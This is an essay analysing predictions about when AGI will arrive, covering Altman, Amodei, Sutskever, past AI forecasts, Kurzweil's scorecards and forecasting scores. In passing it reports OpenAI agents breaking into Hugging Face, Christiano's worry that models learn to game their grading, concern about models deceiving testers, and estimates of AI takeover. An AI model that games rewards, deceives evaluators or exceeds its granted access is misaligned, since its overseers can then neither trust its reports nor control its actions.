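
### Extending a trend line

Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* gives the standard argument from trends. AI has improved smoothly for about a decade as developers added computing power and data. He thinks that if this continues, which he concedes is not certain, AI must become better than people at essentially everything within a few years.

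The argument needs a quantity that has really followed a smooth curve, a reason to think the curve will continue, and a link between some point on the curve and the event. The first is in good shape. One such quantity is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Models read text in small pieces called tokens. For a text of N tokens, where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it,

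perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ ).

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10, which matches the uncertainty of a random choice among ten equally likely options.

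The link between the perplexity curve and the arrival of AGI is weak because no known value of perplexity marks the point where a model becomes better than people at everything. When perplexity falls smoothly, we can expect the next model to predict text better and, from experience, probably to be more useful. But people have mostly found out how much more useful a model is, and at which jobs, after training it.

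Insiders also disagree about whether the curve will continue. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research. He doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale alone would transform what models can do. He still expected a machine that learns as well as a person within 5 to 20 years, so his forecast did not depend on the curve.

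Extending a trend is a good way to forecast, and over a year or two it often beats expert intuition. It deserves more trust when the speaker names the quantity, extends it by much less than the length of the record, and mentions what could change the trend. Amodei meets the third condition and nearly meets the second, but he falls short on the first because no one has plotted "better than humans at essentially everything" as a quantity.

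### Calling it inevitable

At the University of Toronto's graduation ceremony in June 2025, Sutskever told students that the day will come when AI can do everything people can do. He reasoned that the brain is a biological computer, so a digital computer should be able to do the same things. This is an argument that such a machine is possible, but his prediction also assumes that people will keep trying until they succeed, which the argument does not support.

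In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that powerful AI was probably inevitable once people had invented the transistor, and that stopping it is untenable because if one company stops, others will carry on nearly as fast. His argument about incentives probably shows that no single company can prevent AGI by giving up, but it shows less about governments acting together. Many countries ban human reproductive cloning, and no laboratory has credibly reported a cloned baby, although biologists have cloned sheep since 1996 and monkeys since 2017. But AI offers far more money and military advantage than cloning a person does, so the comparison refutes only the strong claim that people will build whatever they can.

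Speakers often suggest that AGI is near through their choice of verb. In September 2026, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, published a memo about "sovereign agents", AI systems that run with no human owner. In a passage that Axios (2026) quotes, he writes that their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) "will not reside in any single place that a human can" switch off. Whether such agents exist in ten years depends partly on what OpenAI and a few other companies release, but writing "will not" instead of "may not" hides that.

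How a prediction about AI comes across depends on who makes it and who hears it. Sutskever also told the graduates that AI would affect their lives whether they liked it or not. This is sensible advice for new graduates, who can't do much about the pace of AI research. It is stranger coming from the head of a laboratory, who is one of the few people with some influence over it.

### Private knowledge

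On 2 September 2026, the day before OpenAI released Astra, Altman promised "much, much, much more capable models coming soon" and told Axios, "Take our word for it". He made a similar appeal in his January 2025 essay *Reflections*, where he expected that in the next few years "everyone will see what we see", as the Marketing AI Institute quotes him. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that he has watched five years of progress from inside Anthropic, can see how the next few months of models are shaping up, and feels the clock ticking down.

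Insiders know things that the public doesn't, because laboratories test models for months before release. Someone who has used an unreleased model has better evidence about the coming months than anyone outside. Within days of Altman's remark, OpenAI published the Navier-Stokes proof that an internal model stronger than Astra had found, so he wasn't bluffing about having a better model.

But insiders who have seen the next model haven't necessarily seen AGI. They can see perhaps a year ahead, and claims about 2030 go well past that. They can also misjudge what they see. According to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, a Chinese account of a podcast interview from July 2026, Altman conceded that he might be too confident about OpenAI's progress and the models it was about to release.

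Secrecy also lets people imagine more than the speaker claimed. In January 2025 the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen suggested that OpenAI was close to a breakthrough with its new reasoning models, and rumours spread that the company had already built AGI in secret. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman had to tell his followers it hadn't and that they should lower their expectations. Two weeks earlier he had written that he was confident OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it".

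A speaker who wants listeners to rely on private knowledge can make the claim checkable without giving away the secret. He could write down what the unreleased model will score on named tests, publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the document so that he can't alter it unnoticed, and release the text along with the model. Or he could let outsiders test the model before its release.

### Promise and catastrophe in one speech

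In the same Axios interview, Altman warned that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody" and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters", but added that he didn't want "to go too doomer" and that everything had gone quite well so far. Onstage at the G20 innovation summit, where the interview took place, he told the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that OpenAI's people were "pragmatic centrists" who avoid both blind optimism and doomerism. Five weeks earlier he had called superintelligence "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world". Amodei puts his hopes and his warnings in separate essays. *Machines of Loving Grace* describes how AI could bring fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology in five to ten, and *The Adolescence of Technology* is about how the same machines could go wrong.

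A speaker can consistently describe superintelligence as both beneficial and dangerous. Nuclear physics gave us cancer treatment and the hydrogen bomb, and a speaker who mentioned only one of them would leave out half the subject. Someone who really expects superintelligence ought to talk about both its benefits and its dangers.

Both halves of the pairing assume that the machine will be enormously powerful and is coming soon, so the discussion moves to whether this will be good or bad, and nobody has to defend the assumption. The word "centrist" has the same effect, because Altman's centre lies between people who think superintelligence will be wonderful and people who think it will kill us. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, with people staying in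 charge. They may be wrong, but Altman's range of views leaves theirs out.

### The special generation

Sutskever told the Toronto graduates that they were living in the most unusual time ever, and that although people often say this, it was now true. Amodei says humanity is entering a rite of passage that will test it as a species. Hassabis told the Guardian in August 2025 that the change could be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and ten times faster. Son has gone furthest, telling his shareholders in 2024 that he believed he was born to bring about superintelligence.

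In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020), the philosopher William MacAskill gives a reason to be suspicious of claims that we live at the most influential time in history. If humanity survives for a very long time, an enormous number of people will live, and only a tiny share of them can live at that time. So before looking at any evidence, we should think it very unlikely that we do, and we should want strong evidence to change our minds. The philosopher Toby Ord replied that this starting assumption is wrong. Early generations can affect everyone who comes after them, and could prevent later generations from existing by going extinct, so influence is likely to be concentrated near the beginning of human history, which is where we would be.

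I find it hard to see how a speaker could establish from a stage that this generation is unusual. The claim adds little to the argument in these talks. If AGI is coming in three years, this generation is obviously unusual, but if it isn't, feeling that the moment is unusual doesn't bring AGI any closer. The claim does affect listeners, by giving them a part in the story. That can be fair when the speaker asks for something specific that only people alive now can do. In August 1945 people really were living through something new, and physicists who told the public so could cite the atomic bomb as evidence.

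### The hedge that fits any outcome

Altman has made so many statements about AGI that his hedging is easy to trace. In September 2024 he wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, though it could take longer. Two thousand days from then would be March 2030, and five thousand would be mid-2038. In January 2025 he said that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies", as TIME quoted him. By the summer he was calling AGI "not a super-useful term". On a podcast that December he said that "we never defined that" and suggested that AGI might already have arrived, according to Windows Central.

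In 2026, Sam Altman told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he said he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that AGI still needed "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", as quoted in *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. In July he described AGI as very close.

Each of these statements is defensible, and a forecaster should change his estimate as the models change, as long as he replaces the old one and gives a reason. But these statements don't replace one another. Together they place AGI in the past, the present and the future, so almost anything that happens will agree with one of them. To his credit, Altman proposed on the December podcast to define superintelligence as a system that is better than any person, even one with AI's help, at being president of the United States, running a major company or leading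 a large scientific laboratory. Outsiders could recognise such a system if they saw it, though the test would be difficult to run.

The meaning of "singularity" has softened in the same way. On the Relentless podcast in July 2026, Altman said that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Musk agreed on X. Vinge's singularity was a point beyond which nobody could foresee events, but the one in Altman's June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* is gradual, and ordinary life continues through it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, points out that people could treat each new AI ability as another sign that this kind of singularity has begun. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told him that a real singularity would require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. By that standard, the OpenAI agents that had just broken into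 the AI platform Hugging Face did not qualify, because they were still pursuing a task that people had set, and OpenAI could shut them down.

A newer approach is to leave the judgment to people in the future. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, notes that Altman and Brockman both invited people to imagine looking back on Astra's release as the moment when AGI arrived. Because that judgment lies in the future, nobody can contradict it now.

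Speakers who are honest about their uncertainty differ in how much they risk being shown wrong. Amodei writes that powerful AI could be one or two years away but might be considerably further off, which is candid, but no result would count against him. Hassabis takes a small risk by giving a probability of 50%. If he makes ten predictions at 50%, about five should come true, and if none or all of them do, that would suggest his probabilities were wrong.

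### Altman's end-of-year date

In August 2026 Altman told TIME that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system that he would call AGI (Heath, 2026, *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*). *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026), in the newsletter Latent Space, described this prediction as too important to skip, although the newsletter normally avoids AGI timelines as "ill defined and unaccountable".

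Altman's prediction has a precise date, 31 December 2026, but the rest of it is less clear. He predicts that a system will exist inside OpenAI, where outsiders can't examine it. The threshold is whatever he would call AGI, and his use of the term has changed a good deal. The reports of his statement give no probability. Altman is also the judge, so he has predicted what he will be willing to say about his own company's product in four months, and he is in an unusually strong position to make that come true. Brockman had already said in September that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, so the company's two leaders may not be using the same threshold.

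Latent Space summarised the claim slightly differently, as an estimate that OpenAI will "declare AGI achieved internally" by December. A declaration would be public, so anyone could check whether OpenAI had made it, but it would not prove that OpenAI had achieved AGI.

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set a related target of an AI system with the abilities of a "research intern" by September 2026, as The Decoder reported. In August 2026 he said that Astra had met the target, on schedule. This is a much better target than "AGI", because research managers know roughly what an intern can do. But Pachocki both set the target and announced that the company had met it. OpenAI could have asked a few university laboratories to try Astra as a research intern for a summer and report the results.

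Altman could make his claim testable by giving, for instance, an 80% chance that by 31 December a model inside OpenAI will match or beat human experts in most of the occupations in GDPval, as judged by graders from outside the company. Readers could still deny that such a model was AGI, but they could no longer disagree about whether his prediction had come true.

### Warnings under the same test

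People who warn about AI use many of the same devices, and their claims need the same five parts. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. In the attention that followed, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend), personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%, but judged current models low-risk. The newsletter *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) describes both. In November, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (*'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia, 2026).

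| | Coxon | Hubinger | Christiano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Human extinction | Human extinction | AI takeover |
| Threshold | Clear | Clear | Unclear: how much control must AI have? |
| Date | None reported | About September 2036 | About November 2029 |
| Probability | "Could" | Above 10% | "High" |
| Judge | Nobody | Nobody, if it happens | Possibly nobody, if it happens |

Coxon's warning about extinction can't be proven wrong, because "could" is true of anything with a chance above zero. His other claim, about whether two companies are behaving responsibly, is easier to examine because it concerns the present, and people can compare what the companies promised with what they did. His resignation is evidence that he meant what he said, but it doesn't show that he is right.

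Hubinger's estimate gives a probability and a time frame, but it is still almost impossible to test. Suppose that one expert puts the risk at 10% and another at 0.1%, and that you think each is equally likely to be right. If we are all alive in ten years, the first expert will have given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99.9%, so your confidence in the first should fall only from 50% to about 47%. "Above 10%" is also just a lower bound, which covers both 11% and 60%. Anyone who wants to judge the estimate before 2036 has to look at Hubinger's reasons and the predictions that follow from them, for example about how often models deceive the people who test them.

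Christiano deserves credit for giving a close date, but "high" is a poor substitute for a number. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who ran the office responsible, later asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Christiano was more precise in April 2023, when he published a 22% probability of an AI takeover and warned that his numbers were unstable. A listener in Toronto couldn't tell whether "high" meant that he had raised his estimate.

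He did give a mechanism. Training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and he worries that they are learning to game the grading. Researchers can look for that now, so it would be a better subject for argument than the date. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped start the current era of AI, said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than expected and that we don't know how to keep it under control. He gave no date for the first claim, but the second is about what researchers know today, so anyone who has a method of control could refute it by demonstrating the method.

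Unlike a promise, a warning can be excused for not coming true if people acted on it. Someone who shouts that a child is about to run into the road hopes to be wrong, and if somebody grabs the child, the shout was not a failed prediction. The same applies to Christiano's warning if governments and companies react. But speakers can only use this excuse if they state the condition in advance, as in "unless laboratories do X by 2028". Otherwise, if 2029 passes without a disaster, people who believed the warning will think it worked, and everyone else will think it was a false alarm.

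### The call for limits

In the second half of 2026 the heads of the companies began to sound more like the people warning about them. On 25 August TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* quoted Altman speaking this way, and in September he told Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) that safety, not business pressure, had to set the pace. That month he also asked the UN Security Council for shared standards for the most advanced AI. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reported that on 18 November he told the New York Times that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea" and could happen by accident or design. Meta's Alexandr Wang also warned against a "handover" to machines.

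In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. On 30 November 2026, he and Brockman went further, proposing in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a laboratory would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it.

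The proposal lacks the same details as the predictions. Constantin notes that it doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or say what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as the post, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The first limit can't stop anyone yet because it has no number, but Downes's description goes a bit too far. The post ties that limit to whether people can still monitor what models are doing, which researchers can test, and it points out that OpenAI paused training its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

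The post suggests perplexity as the shared measure, but that makes the phrase "relative to people" problematic. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had people compete with language models at guessing the next token in ordinary web text, and reported in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that people lost even to small models that could barely hold a conversation. By that measure, AI passed people years ago. Perplexity can rank models against each other, so laboratories could use it to agree not to go below some value, but someone would need another way to work out how far above human ability that value lies.

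The post is also hard to reconcile with claims that superintelligence is inevitable. Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and they give their belief in human control as the reason both to build and to set limits. But an offer never to build superintelligence only makes sense if people can decide not to build it, so a speaker who has made that offer can no longer consistently tell an audience that it is coming whatever anyone does.

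## How have earlier predictions turned out?

AI researchers have been making predictions like Altman's and Musk's since the 1950s, and many of the dates they gave have passed. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had helped write one of the first AI programs, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965 Simon went further and wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". In 1967 Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, predicted that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within a generation". The chess prediction came true 29 years late, and the other two failed.

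In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a scathing report on AI for Britain's research council, and by the next year the British and American governments had stopped paying for most open-ended AI research. Funding returned in the early 1980s. Japan began a ten-year "Fifth Generation" project whose goals included casual conversation with a computer, and companies bought expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists. The Japanese project never met those goals, and confidence in AI collapsed again in the late 1980s. Researchers call these slumps AI winters.

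By the 1990s AI researchers had a reputation for promising too much. Many refused to name dates, and avoided talking about human-level AI in case people took them for dreamers. A few kept making predictions. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists one by Hans Moravec, a robotics pioneer, who wrote in 1988 that he expected computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010. The website collects only failed predictions, so readers can't use it to work out how often such predictions fail.

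### Ninety-five predictions

Working for the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI. Of these, 95 gave a date for a machine with human-level abilities. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed those 95 in *How We're Predicting AI*.

Stuart Armstrong first reduced each prediction to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which someone gave a 50% chance, or the median for a group of experts. If someone predicted only a partial AI or a superintelligence, he used that date unchanged. This involved some guesswork, because a person who says "within thirty years" might mean thirty years or ten.

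The predictions often differed by fifty years. The most common predicted wait was 16 to 25 years, given in 34 of the 95 predictions, so the joke that AGI is always twenty years away fits about a third of them. Fifteen predictions had failed by 2012, and their predicted waits were similar to those in the rest.

One explanation for why predictions cluster around twenty years is that this is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but too far off for anyone to prove the researcher wrong while it still matters. But always expecting the same wait isn't necessarily irrational. A radioactive atom with an expected life of 25 years still has an expected 25 years left after surviving for a decade. Physicists know this from observing huge numbers of atoms decay, but there are no observations of any civilisation inventing AGI.

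Armstrong and Sotala expected poor predictions mainly because of this lack of feedback. Experts tend to judge well when they repeat a task and quickly find out whether they were right, but someone who predicts AGI for 2040 does neither.

### The missing experts

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from other people's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that this was a mistake. Armstrong and Sotala's public spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert, so they had used a column for how each person reached a prediction and counted the 62 entries marked "expert authority" as the experts. That label could cover an AI researcher who gave no reasons or a journalist who quoted one. Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and several others appeared in both groups, so the study was partly comparing people with themselves. Sotala (2016),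 under the same title, accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the mistake because he and Armstrong had published their data.

When Armstrong redid the analysis with properly sorted groups, differences appeared. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54% expected human-level AI 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of other AI researchers. The groups were small, but AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* shows a similar gap in the 65 predictions left after removing duplicates and other doubtful entries. For predictions made since 2000, the median predicted date was 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it, so we can't infer from this gap which group knows more.

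AI Impacts also found that similar people, when surveyed, gave dates roughly a decade later than those in these public statements. People who volunteer a prediction are more likely to have something exciting to say than people who answer a questionnaire, so audiences at talks probably hear earlier dates than the field as a whole would give.

This seems to have been true in Simon's day too. All six predictions in the dataset from before 1980 gave a wait shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. But when the British researcher Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many computer scientists in the early 1970s, most expected human-level AI to take more than twenty years. Simon and Minsky were among the most eminent people in AI, but not everyone in the field shared their views.

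### Just in time to live forever

People may also predict that AGI will arrive within their own lifetimes because they want it to save them from dying. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to copy their minds into computers and expected the technology to arrive in time for them. For a 1993 talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", she plotted such predictions against the year each person would turn seventy. Her colleague Rodney Brooks later wrote that the years matched in every case.

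Maes didn't keep the data. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired, gathered a new set and named a law after her and the journalist Joel Garreau. *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a post on his blog The Technium, states that most favourable predictions about technology tend to fall within the predictor's lifetime. In Kelly's chart, half of the predictors expected the singularity before they died, assuming they lived to 100. This is weak support for the law, because a forty-year-old who predicts anything less than sixty years ahead will fit it, whatever the motive.

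Armstrong and Sotala tested the more specific claim that people expect AI at about the time they would otherwise die. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of it. If the claim were true, a sixty-year-old would also predict a much shorter wait than a thirty-year-old, but AI Impacts found almost no relation between age and predicted wait (a correlation of −0.017).

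So the law probably doesn't hold for human-level AI. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* suggests that it might still hold for mind uploading, the technology Maes studied, which could save a person directly. Wishful thinking could also affect predicted dates in ways unrelated to age. Researchers could check whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner.

### Kurzweil's scores

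Kurzweil is unusual among enthusiasts because he has published hundreds of predictions with dates. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded his own 147 predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong.

Others have judged Kurzweil's predictions much less generously. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided the same book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked two groups of volunteers to rate them from true to false. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, graded a list of predictions from Wikipedia that one of Kurzweil's admirers had cited as proof of his accuracy.

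| Scorer | Predictions scored | Right, at least roughly | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2%, with 12% partly correct |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 statements for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Armstrong's second group | The same 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Luu | The Wikipedia list | 7% | Not given |

Luu's figure isn't directly comparable with the others because it covers a different list of predictions. But the first three rows cover the same book and range from 30% to 86%. Much of the disagreement comes from the predictions' loose wording. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" and counted this as true because people clipped iPods to their sleeves and wore hearing aids with chips in them. A volunteer who pictured a computer sewn into a jacket would have marked the prediction false.

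Scorers also have to decide what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so Kurzweil got credit for predicting that local roads would mostly stay the same.

Kurzweil's best predictions were about computing. In the 1980s he expected a computer to beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did it in 1997. He did worse on biology. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year. Luu points out that Kurzweil started from a gain of "almost a half a year" per year, when the real figure in the United States was about 0.2 years. His longer forecasts also did worse. Armstrong recruited 34 people to judge Kurzweil's predictions for 2019,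 and they rated about half of them simply false.

A percentage also depends on how bold the predictions were. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, because Caplan mostly bets against other people's wild claims. Kurzweil could have raised his score by making easier predictions. As Armstrong argues, even 30% may be respectable for specific claims about technology ten years ahead, but it is far below 86%.

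Kurzweil's most important prediction has not been settled yet. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) set out the rules in advance. The test is stricter than the five-minute chats that GPT-4.5 passed, but he may well win. In late 2025, forecasters answering *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) gave him an 85% chance. In September 2026 he still gave 2029 as his date for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity, according to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*.

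More recent speakers have missed dates too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five predictions by September, four of them as misses. The misses include Hinton's 2016 claim that AI would outdo radiologists within five years and Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Musk has since moved his date to 2026 or 2027. The site is anonymous and picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence of how accurate AI predictions are overall.

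### Predictions that were too cautious

Sceptics have also made wrong predictions. In 1979 Hofstadter predicted that no program built only for chess would ever beat every human player, because a program that good would need general intelligence and might get bored of chess. Deep Blue proved him wrong in 1997. The same year, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat people at Go, but it took 19.

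The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was right more often than his reputation suggests. In the 1960s he argued that programs made of explicit rules couldn't reproduce human intuition, and he was largely right about the programs of his time. He also mocked their chess, but lost a game to one of them in 1967. His argument is much weaker against systems that learn from examples, as today's do.

Many sceptical claims are as hard to check as Altman's. In 2014 the roboticist Alan Winfield compared the gap between current computers and human-level AI to the gap between current spaceflight and travel faster than light. That sounds badly wrong now, but he gave no date, so it hasn't strictly failed. Brooks's predictions are easier to check. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions with dates running to 2050, and he scores them publicly every January, starting with *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01*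 (Brooks, 2019).

The clearest evidence of overly cautious predictions comes from a forecasting tournament held between June and October 2022. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 participants and 38 questions that were settled by mid-2025. Some participants were specialists, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology.

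According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, specialists had given a 21.4% chance that AI would reach the scores it did on MATH, a set of competition problems, and superforecasters had given 9.3%. For MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, the figures were 25% and 7.2%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance of that happening by then.

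Events with a 9% chance do happen, but several unlikely results in the same direction suggest a mistake. It may have been a single mistake, since anyone who misjudged the pace of AI would get all these questions wrong. Forecasters also learned. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* argues that, by the time of the Olympiad, earlier results had already shown that AI could solve problems of similar difficulty. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasts for 2025 were mostly close, except on a cybersecurity test, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

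In a review published by Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, benchmark scores rose faster than forecasters expected, while computing power, the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures rose more slowly. So a forecaster can underestimate the next test score and still overestimate what will follow from it. Accuracy also depends on how demanding the prediction is. In *Hurtling through 2026*, a mid-year check of personal predictions, a modest prediction about AI making games from a short prompt had probably come true early, but a harder one, requiring ten hours of play as good as an acclaimed text adventure, clearly hadn't.

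### The proofs of 2026

In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala distinguished insight from grind, meaning progress from steady work and money. People can predict grind fairly well. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, and they asked how anyone could estimate when it would be solved. They took its age as a hint that a proof was probably not imminent.

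On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude, the company's AI. He guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it the next day. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran separate checks that confirmed both this proof and a proof of a more general version of the hypothesis.

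It followed several other results. The Decoder reported in May that an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In July Terence Tao explained a counterexample, found with Anthropic's Fable, to the long-standing Jacobian conjecture in algebra. OpenAI's models proved the Unique Games Conjecture in October, and in November both companies released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described on his blog.

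Armstrong and Sotala's other example of an insight whose timing nobody can predict was P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. It is still open, and experts disagree about how long it will remain open. Aaronson wrote in November that he felt in his bones that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far". In December Lance Fortnow, who works in the same field, repeated his old prediction that he would not see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine".

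### What the misses imply

A common argument against today's predictions is that people have been announcing AGI for seventy years and have always been wrong. This is a good reason to give an announcement less weight. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, shows how much less:

odds after the announcement = odds before × P(announcement if AGI is near) ÷ P(announcement if AGI is far)

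If company heads would say AGI is near whether or not it is, both probabilities are 1, and hearing them say it shouldn't change your estimate. Past false alarms are evidence that the second probability, of their saying it when AGI isn't near, is high, so they bring the fraction down towards 1. They can't bring it below 1 unless speakers are less likely to announce AGI when it is near than when it isn't, and there is no obvious reason why they would be. False alarms can therefore make an announcement worthless as evidence, but they don't make it evidence that AGI is far away.

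The long wait for AGI is itself some evidence against its arriving soon. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule estimates the chance of a first success after *n* failures as 1/(*n* + 2). If we treat each year since 1956 as one failed attempt at AGI, the chance for the next year is 1/72, or about 1.4%. But the rule assumes that we know nothing except how long people have been trying. Applied to the Riemann hypothesis in 2012, it gives only about an 8% chance of a proof by the end of 2026. By October 2026, AI had settled a series of famous conjectures, and anyone still using the rule would have ignored that evidence, which was the best available.

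People can wrongly predict the date of a one-time event many times before it happens, so their failures don't show that it never will. No chess program beat the world champion in a match until 1997, 29 years after Simon and Newell's deadline. Someone who concluded in 1996 that programs would keep failing could have cited a long record, but would have been wrong within a year. Sceptics' past errors are not conclusive either, and Hofstadter's mistake about chess doesn't show that Brooks is wrong about robots.

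It is more useful to ask why a particular prediction failed and whether the new one depends on the same step. Simon had evidence for his. The program he wrote with Newell proved dozens of theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a work of logic, and he concluded that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". A speaker who cites the Riemann proof as a sign that AGI is near makes a similar inference. The step is smaller now, because Simon's program proved theorems that people had already proved and could do little else, while today's models find new proofs, write software and draft contracts. But they still fell short in Epoch's tests of ordinary office work.

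## What do forecasters who keep score say now?

Kurzweil could grade his own predictions 86% correct because nobody had settled in advance what they meant. Forecasters who keep score try to prevent this. They state what will happen, by when, and with what probability. They also set a resolution criterion, which is the rule for deciding whether the forecast came true. They publish the forecast where they can't quietly delete it, and calculate a score once the date has passed.

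Every autumn, the investor Nathan Benaich publishes predictions for the next 12 months in his State of AI Report, and a year later he grades them. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that Benaich marked two of the previous year's ten predictions right, five partly right and three wrong. In October 2026 he made nine more, and the last is simply "AGI 2027". Lee points out that Benaich didn't define AGI, so he will have to decide what he meant by it before he can grade that prediction next autumn.

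### The Brier score

The usual score for a probability is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question,

Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is a penalty, so lower is better. Suppose Ann gives an 80% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 and Bob gives 20%. If AGI doesn't come, Ann's penalty is 0.8² = 0.64 and Bob's is 0.2² = 0.04. If it does come, the penalties swap. Someone who says 50% gets 0.25 either way.

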